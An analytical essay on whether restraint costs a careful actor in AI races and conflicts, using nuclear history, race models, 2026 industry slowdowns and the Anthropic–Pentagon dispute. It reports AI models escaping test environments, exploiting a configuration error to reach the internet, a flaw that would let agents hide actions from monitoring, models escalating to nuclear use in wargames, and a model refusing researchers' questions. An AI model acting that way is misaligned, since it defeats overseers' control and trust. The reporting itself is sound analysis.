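The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For just over four years, only the United States could build a weapon capable of destroying most of a city. But it had very few of them: figures that the historian David Alan Rosenberg published in 1982 put the stockpile at nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 bombers could carry them.

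In 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the American war plan, which called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from overrunning parts of western Europe. The Soviet Union had lost around ten times as many people in the Second World War and had kept fighting.

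American officials did not know how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. As late as July 1949, American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway estimated that spying shortened the Soviet project by a year or two.

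Some Americans and Europeans wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unreliable country's capacity to build atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Calls for preventive war continued after the Soviet test. In September 1950 the Air Force suspended Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war the same month.

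In 1946 the United States, rather than attacking, proposed that an international authority take control of atomic energy and offered to give up its own bombs afterward. The Soviet Union refused. While the American monopoly lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The bomb didn't make Soviet forces reopen the roads, though it may have discouraged them from shooting down the aircraft that supplied the city.

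Bostrom's example of a government that declined to take over the world is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. For most of those four years, the United States could not have conquered the Soviet Union with sacrifices its voters would have accepted. By 1953 it had more than 1,000 bombs and the Soviets had perhaps 120, but an attack would have invited nuclear retaliation, at least against American allies. The United States never had a monopoly and a huge arsenal at the same time. A leader in AI might have both if its systems could design and build new weapons within months.

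Other military inventions gave their inventors even less advantage. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, which made its own large fleet of older battleships nearly obsolete, and Germany began building similar ships the next year. Britain also introduced the tank and the aircraft carrier, but other countries later made better use of both. Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a new way of fighting spreads slowly when it is expensive and when armed forces must reorganise to use it. Few navies could afford carriers or learn to operate them, so the countries that did kept their advantage for decades.

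### Inventing a technology or spreading it

General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, have uses throughout an economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise more by spreading such technologies widely than by inventing them or dominating the newest industry. Adoption takes decades and depends on many ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to local needs. A short lead in invention therefore matters much less than a lasting advantage in adoption.

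Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, he attributes Britain's rise to the spread of iron machinery through many trades, helped by its large supply of skilled mechanics, rather than to cotton, its most spectacular industry. In the second, the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts and by training many more mechanical engineers, even though Germany led in chemicals and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. In the third, the United States used computers more widely and stayed ahead, although Japan made about half of the world's computer chips in the late 1980s.

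Three cases is a small sample, and each has other explanations. The economic historian Robert Allen attributes Britain's early industrialisation to high wages and cheap coal, while Gavin Wright emphasises America's abundant minerals. Japan's stagnation after 1990 followed the collapse of an enormous property and stock market bubble. Winning a technology race is also hard to separate from having a stronger economy to begin with. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one commenter argued that Germany's shortage of trucks in the Second World War came from losing the race to build a car industry, while others blamed its smaller industrial base and lack of oil.

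Ding's theory is also about economic power over decades, and a weapon doesn't need to spread through an economy before it can win a war. *Engines of Power* (2023), which he wrote with Allan Dafoe, argues that electricity also changed military power slowly and mainly helped states with strong civilian industry. But both arguments assume that people have to learn how to use the technology. AI systems that could install and adapt themselves might spread through an economy much faster than electricity did.

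If Ding is right about AI, a careful bloc would lose little by reaching each new capability a few months late, and far more by stopping its hospitals, factories and offices from using AI that already exists.

### How far ahead the leading AI developers are

Leads in AI are much shorter than the nuclear monopoly was. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI put the best open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best models overall. Epoch also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

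More recent evidence on the AI gap between the United States and China is mixed. Epoch put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the lag could grow to nine months as American export controls tighten. On one index of general ability, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47. But according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst found in October that the gap on another benchmark, LiveBench, had fallen to 3% from 15% earlier in the year.

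Both results can be correct. LiveBench gave the best American model 83.4 and the best Chinese one 81.1, but two models can score almost the same on a fairly easy test and still differ greatly on harder work. A percentage gap also doesn't show how many months the follower would need to close it. Epoch's estimates do, but they date models by public release, and American companies often hold their best models back for months. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason.

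A lead lasts longer if followers have to make every discovery themselves. ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. These developers can train on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. They can also copy proven methods, buy training materials after prices fall, or steal secrets. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress estimates that this advantage amounts to a 13-month lead, and that distillation recovers about half of those months for the Chinese laboratories. The remaining gap is close to the one Epoch measures.

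The lead might therefore double if the leaders could stop others from following so closely. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Davidson's point that followers start with more clues than inventors still applies, because a developer has to let customers see what its models do. Even if a company hides a model's reasoning, a customer who uses the model to write software gets the code and sees many of the steps that produced it.

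### What a lead of a few months is worth

A lead of a fixed length matters more when progress is faster, in AI research as in economic growth. If AI made AI research three times as fast, a seven-month lead would equal 21 months of progress at today's pace. At ten times the speed, it would equal almost six years.

There is some evidence that this acceleration has begun. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation. His company, Anthropic, also offers examples from other fields. It said in October that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight tasks, with an automated evaluator checking each attempt and no human input between rounds (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*).

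But most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products, and automating parts of research is different from automating all of it. Amodei himself says that AI cannot yet build its successor without people. The gap with China isn't good evidence of acceleration either. A follower seven months behind on the same path would stay seven months behind even if both sped up, and export controls or better defences against distillation could widen the gap without acceleration.

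The leader would also have to use its better AI to gain control. Cyberattacks may be the quickest way, because software spreads immediately and needs no factories. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned AI agents could take over the entire internet, which suggests that an attacker who controlled such a swarm could do great damage before its rivals caught up.

Defenders can use similar AI to find and repair weaknesses. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's agents were testing the company's own security when they found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI reported the flaw, and Brotli's developers released a corrected version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An unscrupulous leader in AI could have kept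 the flaw secret and used it. By reporting it, OpenAI gave up a small means of control and protected Brotli's users, including its own competitors.

Even a leader that could break into most computers would not automatically control territory, soldiers or nuclear weapons. But a few months might be enough to sabotage a rival's AI projects and so extend the lead. A short lead is most dangerous if the leader can use it this way, and matters less if the leader must first build factories or persuade an army to reorganise.

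### How a race affects caution

When several developers believe the first to build powerful AI will gain an enormous advantage, each has a reason to skimp on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this idea.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins the race. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, winning depends more on capability than on skipping precautions.

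Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each such win is worth s × e more to it than leaving success to a rival. But if the team would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. Nobody wants to change their choice when the two are equal, which gives

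s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams make each team less cautious, because each has less chance of winning if it does nothing and so loses less by taking a risk.

The next table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
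| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams discover when they are weak or when a rival is close behind. Reducing enmity makes it safer. If e falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster with five uninformed teams drops from 60% to 20%. Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, when teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

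When everyone's capability is known, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If it is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. This is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can prevent it only by choosing

s = Δ / e

up to complete safety. With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves the leader with an 80% chance of causing a disaster, while a lead of 0.5 reduces that to 50%.

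Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team takes more risk whenever it benefits from doing so, but a restrained team might refuse. Suppose two teams don't know their capabilities, with μ = 1 and e = 1. Each would normally choose a safety level of s = 0.5, which gives each a 25% chance of building a successful AI and leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If one team secretly insists on complete safety, its chance of success halves to 12.5%, and the chance of disaster falls only to 44%.

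If the rival instead knows about the commitment and believes it, it no longer has to take such large risks to win, so its best choice of safety rises to about 0.82. The careful team then has a 33% chance of success, the rival has 54%, and the chance of disaster is only 12%. The careful team is better off than if it had also cut corners, though its rival gains more. A race can therefore become safer when teams know about one another's precautions, even where knowing about one another's capabilities makes it more dangerous.

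The model assumes one race with one winner and leaves out copying. If followers can soon reproduce the leader's system, being first is worth less and teams have less reason to take risks. But the winner-takes-all assumption is more accurate if the first system lets its owner hold everyone else back.

### What developers did about the pressure in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, and dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to how the leader behaves in the race model, where its precautions depend on its lead. The change makes sense if pausing would only let a less careful company take the lead, but it also means that Anthropic could continue development with inadequate safeguards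 when the race is closest and the pressure to neglect safety is greatest.

Several developers slowed down later in the year, at first because their systems had escaped control. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model got out of its test environment. The company stopped training its most capable models again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

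OpenAI said its eleven-day pause in September hurt its competitive position. Eleven days is about 5% of a seven-month lead over China and 12% of a three-month lead over another American company. The pause improved security somewhat, because OpenAI closed routes its agents had found out of their restricted environments. But on 22 October the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though neither organisation had verified this.

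On 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to improve AI more slowly. The other leading developers soon agreed. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

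Outside evaluators could give rivals reason to believe that a company is taking precautions, and in the race model that belief made restraint worthwhile. Agreeing on a common pace is harder. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list domestic and foreign competition, the pursuit of profit, and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and would need government support.

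Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) rejected a complete halt and proposed laws to slow development instead. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised, as an experiment, that after building a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it to research more capable ones. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Also on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones.

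### How much of its lead a careful developer gives up

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. On the calendar, it is a fifth of a seven-month lead and almost half of a three-month one. But Anthropic did not stop its smaller-scale research, so the real delay is shorter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports what a model built by his group, the AI Futures Project, predicts for several such measures:

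| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. These figures are medians of very wide ranges and depend on assumptions about how AI research speeds up. If they are even roughly right, Anthropic gave up very little of its lead by delaying pretraining, but also gained the world very little time.

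Critics doubt that the delay was a sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when it had planned to begin. The prospectus for the company's stock market listing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and new models kept appearing on schedule. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural break between training stages.

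A better example of a company sacrificing some of its advantage came earlier in the year, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. Anthropic still had the highest-scoring public model on the index that Tom's Hardware cited towards the end of the year. This is weak evidence that a company can give up part of a lead and stay first, because it covers one company over a few months and nobody knows how far ahead Anthropic would otherwise have been.

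For the United States as a whole, slowing down may reduce its lead over China by less than the length of the delay, because if Chinese developers learn from American models, later releases would slow them down too. ChinaTalk estimates that distillation and similar methods save Chinese developers about six months, so holding back new American models for another six months might leave the gap roughly unchanged. The American companies would still have the better models internally.

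Limits on training would shorten the lead more, though by less than one might expect. If 16 times as much computing power produces a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months, so giving up half of America's computing power would leave more than half of the present seven-month lead. This assumes that the historical relationship between computing power and capability continues and that China remains short of chips. A lead over China also would not protect an American company that slows down from another that refuses to.

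Lighter rules would reduce America's lead even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* observes that the best-known American safety bills mostly set requirements such as having the largest companies disclose how they intend their models to behave. Such rules don't stop anyone from training a better model.

Many American policymakers would still like a larger lead before they agree to slow down. Anthropic argues in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies must stay ahead and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and no one had a clear answer. She attributes much of the reluctance to slow down to exaggerated fears. For example, China's abundant electricity doesn't make up for its shortage of advanced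 chips. And of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

Even a comfortable lead would give a country only limited time. Lifland thinks that making the risk from advanced AI very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. By early December 2026, the two countries had agreed to a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but not to any limit on how fast either could develop AI.

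## Whether restraint loses conflicts

Even if a few conflicts decide most long-run influence, restraint puts a principal at a disadvantage in them only if it makes the principal worse at winning. The contest calculations included an assumed handicap of 10% less effort for the careful bloc than for its rival, but the real handicap depends on the form of restraint. A bloc may limit its violence against civilians, refuse to strike first, keep humans in the chain of command, or decide slowly because many people have to agree.

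### Deciding slowly

Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies are good at war. Critics have long suspected the opposite, because democratic leaders need the consent of voters, legislators and coalition partners. Reiter and Stam counted each participant that won or lost a war between states from 1816 to 1990, 197 cases in all.

| Type of government | Won when it started the war | Won when it was the target |
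|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 14 of 15 (93%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Mixed | 21 of 36 (58%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Dictatorship | 21 of 35 (60%) | 16 of 47 (34%) |

Reiter and Stam give two explanations. Democratic leaders choose their wars carefully, because voters tend to remove leaders who lose and because open debate exposes bad plans. Democratic armies also fight better, with soldiers and officers who show more initiative.

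Which explanation is right matters a good deal to a careful bloc. A state can win nearly every war it starts by attacking only weak opponents, but that does not help it against a rival of its own size. The record of democracies that were attacked is more relevant, and they won in 12 of 19 cases. A sample that small is compatible with a true win rate from about 40% to 80%. Even that range is too narrow, because some of the 19 fought on the same side of the same war.

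Reiter and Stam left out draws. *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (Downes 2009) added them and found that democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win, whether or not they had started the war. The sample is small enough for a few draws to make a large difference. For example, if democracies had also started five wars that ended in draws, their record would fall from 14 wins in 15 wars to 14 in 20, or 70%. Downes also doubts that democratic leaders choose their wars so carefully. President Johnson's senior officials expected escalation in Vietnam to bring a long and costly stalemate. Johnson escalated anyway, partly because he feared that withdrawal would wreck his domestic programme.

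Reiter, Stam and Downes continued the argument in *Correspondence* (2009), and Beckley's finding that wealth explains the apparent advantage of democracies is another reason for doubt. But Downes only questions whether democracies have an advantage and does not find that they have a handicap. The best sign of a handicap is that democracies appear less likely to win the longer a war lasts, as *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) notes. D. Scott Bennett and Stam estimated in 1998 that democracies lost their early advantage after about 18 months, as they became more willing to settle for a draw. A patient rival might exploit this, though part of the pattern could arise because wars against strong opponents also tend to last longer.

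In a war that lasts for years, a legislature has plenty of time to debate. A week of debate would be far more damaging if an AI-run cyberattack could cripple a country in an afternoon. Democracies already deal with the fastest threats by letting commanders act under rules that elected leaders have approved beforehand, and a careful bloc could do the same.

### Limiting violence against civilians

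In the bargaining example based on Slantchev's model, a bloc lost influence because it refused to attack civilians. The example assumes that such attacks work. The best statistical evidence on whether they do comes from wars against insurgents, and two well-known studies reach opposite results.

During the Vietnam War, American advisers regularly graded South Vietnamese hamlets by how far the government or the Viet Cong insurgents controlled them. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), by Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas, compares hamlets that had similar grades in mid-1969 but received different amounts of American bombing, and follows them to the end of the year. Bombing shifted control towards the Viet Cong.

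In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), Jason Lyall matched Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not shell. He compared insurgent attacks before and after the shelling and found that they fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. Lyall argued that the choice of villages was close to random, because Russian gunners often fired at arbitrary times and places and were sometimes drunk.

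*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), by Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin, compares Vietnamese hamlets that were nearly identical but were bombed to different degrees. An American computer program scored each hamlet's security and rounded the score to a grade, and hamlets with worse grades received more bombing. Hamlets just below a rounding threshold were bombed more than those just above it, and later had more insurgent activity. The result from Vietnam therefore can't easily be explained by American pilots choosing to bomb hamlets the government was already losing.

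The two studies also measure different things. Lyall counted attacks, whereas Kocher and his colleagues measured control. Insurgents who firmly control a village have little reason to attack anyone there, so attacks can fall while control shifts in the insurgents' favour. The Viet Cong also had supplies from North Vietnam and could offer some protection to people who joined them, whereas Chechen insurgents were far more isolated, and villagers who feared more shelling may have pressed them to leave. Neither comparison would detect nationwide anger, since it would affect shelled and unshelled villages alike.

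In a later study (2010), Lyall found that attacks fell by about 40% more after pro-Russian Chechens searched a village than after Russians carried out similar searches. The Chechen units knew the people and could tell who was helping the insurgents, so the result suggests that better information can do more than heavier shelling. It doesn't show that gentleness works, because the Chechen units were also notoriously brutal.

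Two rival blocs would fight each other's governments rather than insurgents. Robert Pape studied air campaigns against states in *Bombing to Win* (1996) and concluded that killing civilians rarely made governments give in. Destroying their ability to carry out their military plans worked more often. A ban on attacking civilians therefore probably does little harm to a bloc's chances in most conventional wars, and may even improve them. The important exception is nuclear deterrence, where a bloc that would not threaten cities would need to convince its rival that it could destroy enough military targets to make an attack pointless.

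### Refusing to strike first

Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's forces or take its territory than to defend one's own. A first-strike advantage is slightly different because it depends on timing. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in a few hours, which it could not have done once the Egyptian aircraft were in the air.

Suppose each of two equal blocs has a 65% chance of winning everything if it strikes first, and each loses the equivalent of 20% of the prize if they fight. Striking first is worth 45% of the prize on average, peace is worth 50%, and being struck first is worth 15%, so neither bloc wants a war. But if one thinks there is more than a 14% chance that the other is about to attack, it does better to attack at once. A bloc that can prove it will never strike first removes this fear and makes both sides safer.

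The careful bloc's promise does not protect it from a rival that wants a war. If striking first gave a 75% chance of winning, a first strike would be worth 55% on average, and the rival would attack even if it trusted the careful bloc completely. The careful bloc would be left with an average of 5% when it could have had 55% by attacking first, so its restraint would be disastrous in this case.

Few wars have begun with a state attacking because it believed an enemy was about to attack. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Reiter found only three such wars among 67 between 1816 and 1980: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea, and the 1967 war. He suggested that the political harm a state suffers by starting a war usually outweighs the military benefit. New weapons could change that by making surprise attacks much more effective.

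In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe find that when both sides invest more, the increase can favour the attacker at first and the defender later. On land, for example, a few soldiers can't cover a long border, so a small attacking force finds gaps. Once both sides have large armies, the defender can hold the whole front.

A simple calculation gives the same pattern for cyberattacks. Suppose a program has n flaws, and attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability p. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed:

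attacker's chance = 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^n

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance with ten flaws |
|---|---|
| 5% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 95% | 39% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

AI that makes both sides better at finding flaws could therefore make the world more dangerous for a while and safer afterwards. A bloc that refuses to strike first needs to survive the dangerous period.

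Some evidence suggests that defenders are finding flaws quickly. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some of the organisations testing Anthropic's cybersecurity model counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen used the model to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job the company said had previously taken a larger team several months. Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the organisations have fixed.

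People still have to verify the flaws and approve each repair, and Anthropic expects verification to become a bottleneck. Such a bottleneck could reverse the defender's advantage. In the calculation, when both sides find 99% of flaws, the attacker has a 9% chance of getting in. If the defender's staff can fix only half of what their AI finds, the attacker's chance rises to 99.9%.

### Keeping humans in command

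Few governments require a person to approve every shot. The 2023 version of the American directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It lets weapons select and attack targets without further approval if they pass testing and, in many cases, a review by senior officials. It exempts some defensive systems from that review because people may be too slow to stop a barrage of missiles. In December 2024, 166 states voted at the United Nations for more talks on autonomous weapons and three voted against, but the talks had produced no binding treaty by the end of 2025.

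Some companies set their own limits. OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon prohibit using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, conduct mass domestic surveillance, or make high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The US Air Force tested AI planning tools against human planners in a series of experiments in 2025. It reported that in one experiment the tools produced plans up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans were workable. The human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were workable. After an earlier experiment, however, an Air Force general said some of the AI's plans would not have worked. If a tool takes two minutes to produce a plan and a person spends two more checking it, the process is still much faster than using people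 alone, but it takes twice as long as it would for a rival that skips the check.

The delay from human control also depends on what the person has to approve. If 100 drones will arrive within a minute and an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only 12 shots in that time. An operator who can approve fire against everything in a defined area needs to make only one decision, but that approval would also cover any airliner in the area.

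Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised the share of attack drones in Ukraine reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, mainly because the drones could keep going after jamming cut the pilot's signal. In many of them, a person still chose the target and the machine flew only the last stretch. Militaries can therefore get most of the benefit of autonomy without automating the decision to kill.

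Removing people also causes mistakes. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. A cursory human check slows an army down a little and may catch hardly any errors. Israeli officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they often spent about 20 seconds approving a target picked by an AI system called Lavender, which they believed was wrong in about a tenth of cases. The Israeli military disputed the account.

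A mistaken escalation would be far worse than a mistaken shot. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose to surrender or make a real concession, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare.

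These games are weak evidence about what an army's own AI would do. The models knew of no real victims, the designers chose the options, and Payne did not run the same games with human leaders. Developers have also released much more capable models since. The results do show that a general-purpose model can handle a crisis fluently and still take risks that most governments have avoided since 1945.

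A higher risk of accidental war can outweigh an improvement in fighting ability. Suppose two equal blocs have a 20% chance of war this century. Without a war, each keeps half of the total, while the winner of a war takes everything except the fifth that the war destroys. If one bloc keeps humans in command, and this lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 45%, its expected share is 47.2% of the original total. Removing them would bring its chance of winning back to 50%, but the bloc would be worse off if this raised the chance of war above 28%. Nobody can yet estimate with any confidence how much the chance of war would rise.

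### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shut Anthropic out of its contracts because the company limited military use of its Claude models. Anthropic's commercial business was growing quickly at the time, so we can compare how the same restraint affected its military and commercial business.

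Anthropic was willing to work with the military. It had supported the armed forces since June 2024, and it describes itself as the first frontier AI company to put models on the government's classified networks. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered AI too unreliable, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it thought violated fundamental rights.

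Talks failed, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, replied that the designation plainly covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. Anthropic sued, and the courts divided:

- In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. She also blocked a government-wide ban, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
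- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in this case covers risks from any person, while the law in San Francisco concerned adversaries.

The appeals court accepted that Claude's limits could endanger military operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved cases in which the model refused tasks. Still, an army has reason to worry about AI that may refuse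 an order during a battle, even if the refusal would prevent a crime.

The exclusion was still in force in late November. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) had reported the Pentagon's plans to replace Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thought the court would probably grant the request (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Anthropic still had some government work, and by 1 December approved cybersecurity teams in the American public sector could use its newest cyber model, according to unwire.hk.

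Anthropic's direct losses from the Pentagon's blacklisting look small beside its sales. In court filings summarised in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, its executives expected to lose more than $150 million in annual revenue from Pentagon contracts and thought over $500 million in annual public-sector revenue was at risk. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the third-quarter rate, the public-sector revenue at risk was about 0.7% of annual revenue.

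The indirect losses could be much larger. Anthropic's finance chief warned that frightened commercial customers might bring the total for 2026 to multiple billions of dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts, and one financial firm halved a $10 million contract. A total of $3 billion would be about 9% of the roughly $33 billion Anthropic took in over the first nine months of the year. At the third quarter's growth rate, the company's revenue would grow by 9% in about three weeks. But the forecast came from a company trying to persuade a judge that it faced serious harm, and Anthropic may have gained customers or staff who admired its refusal.

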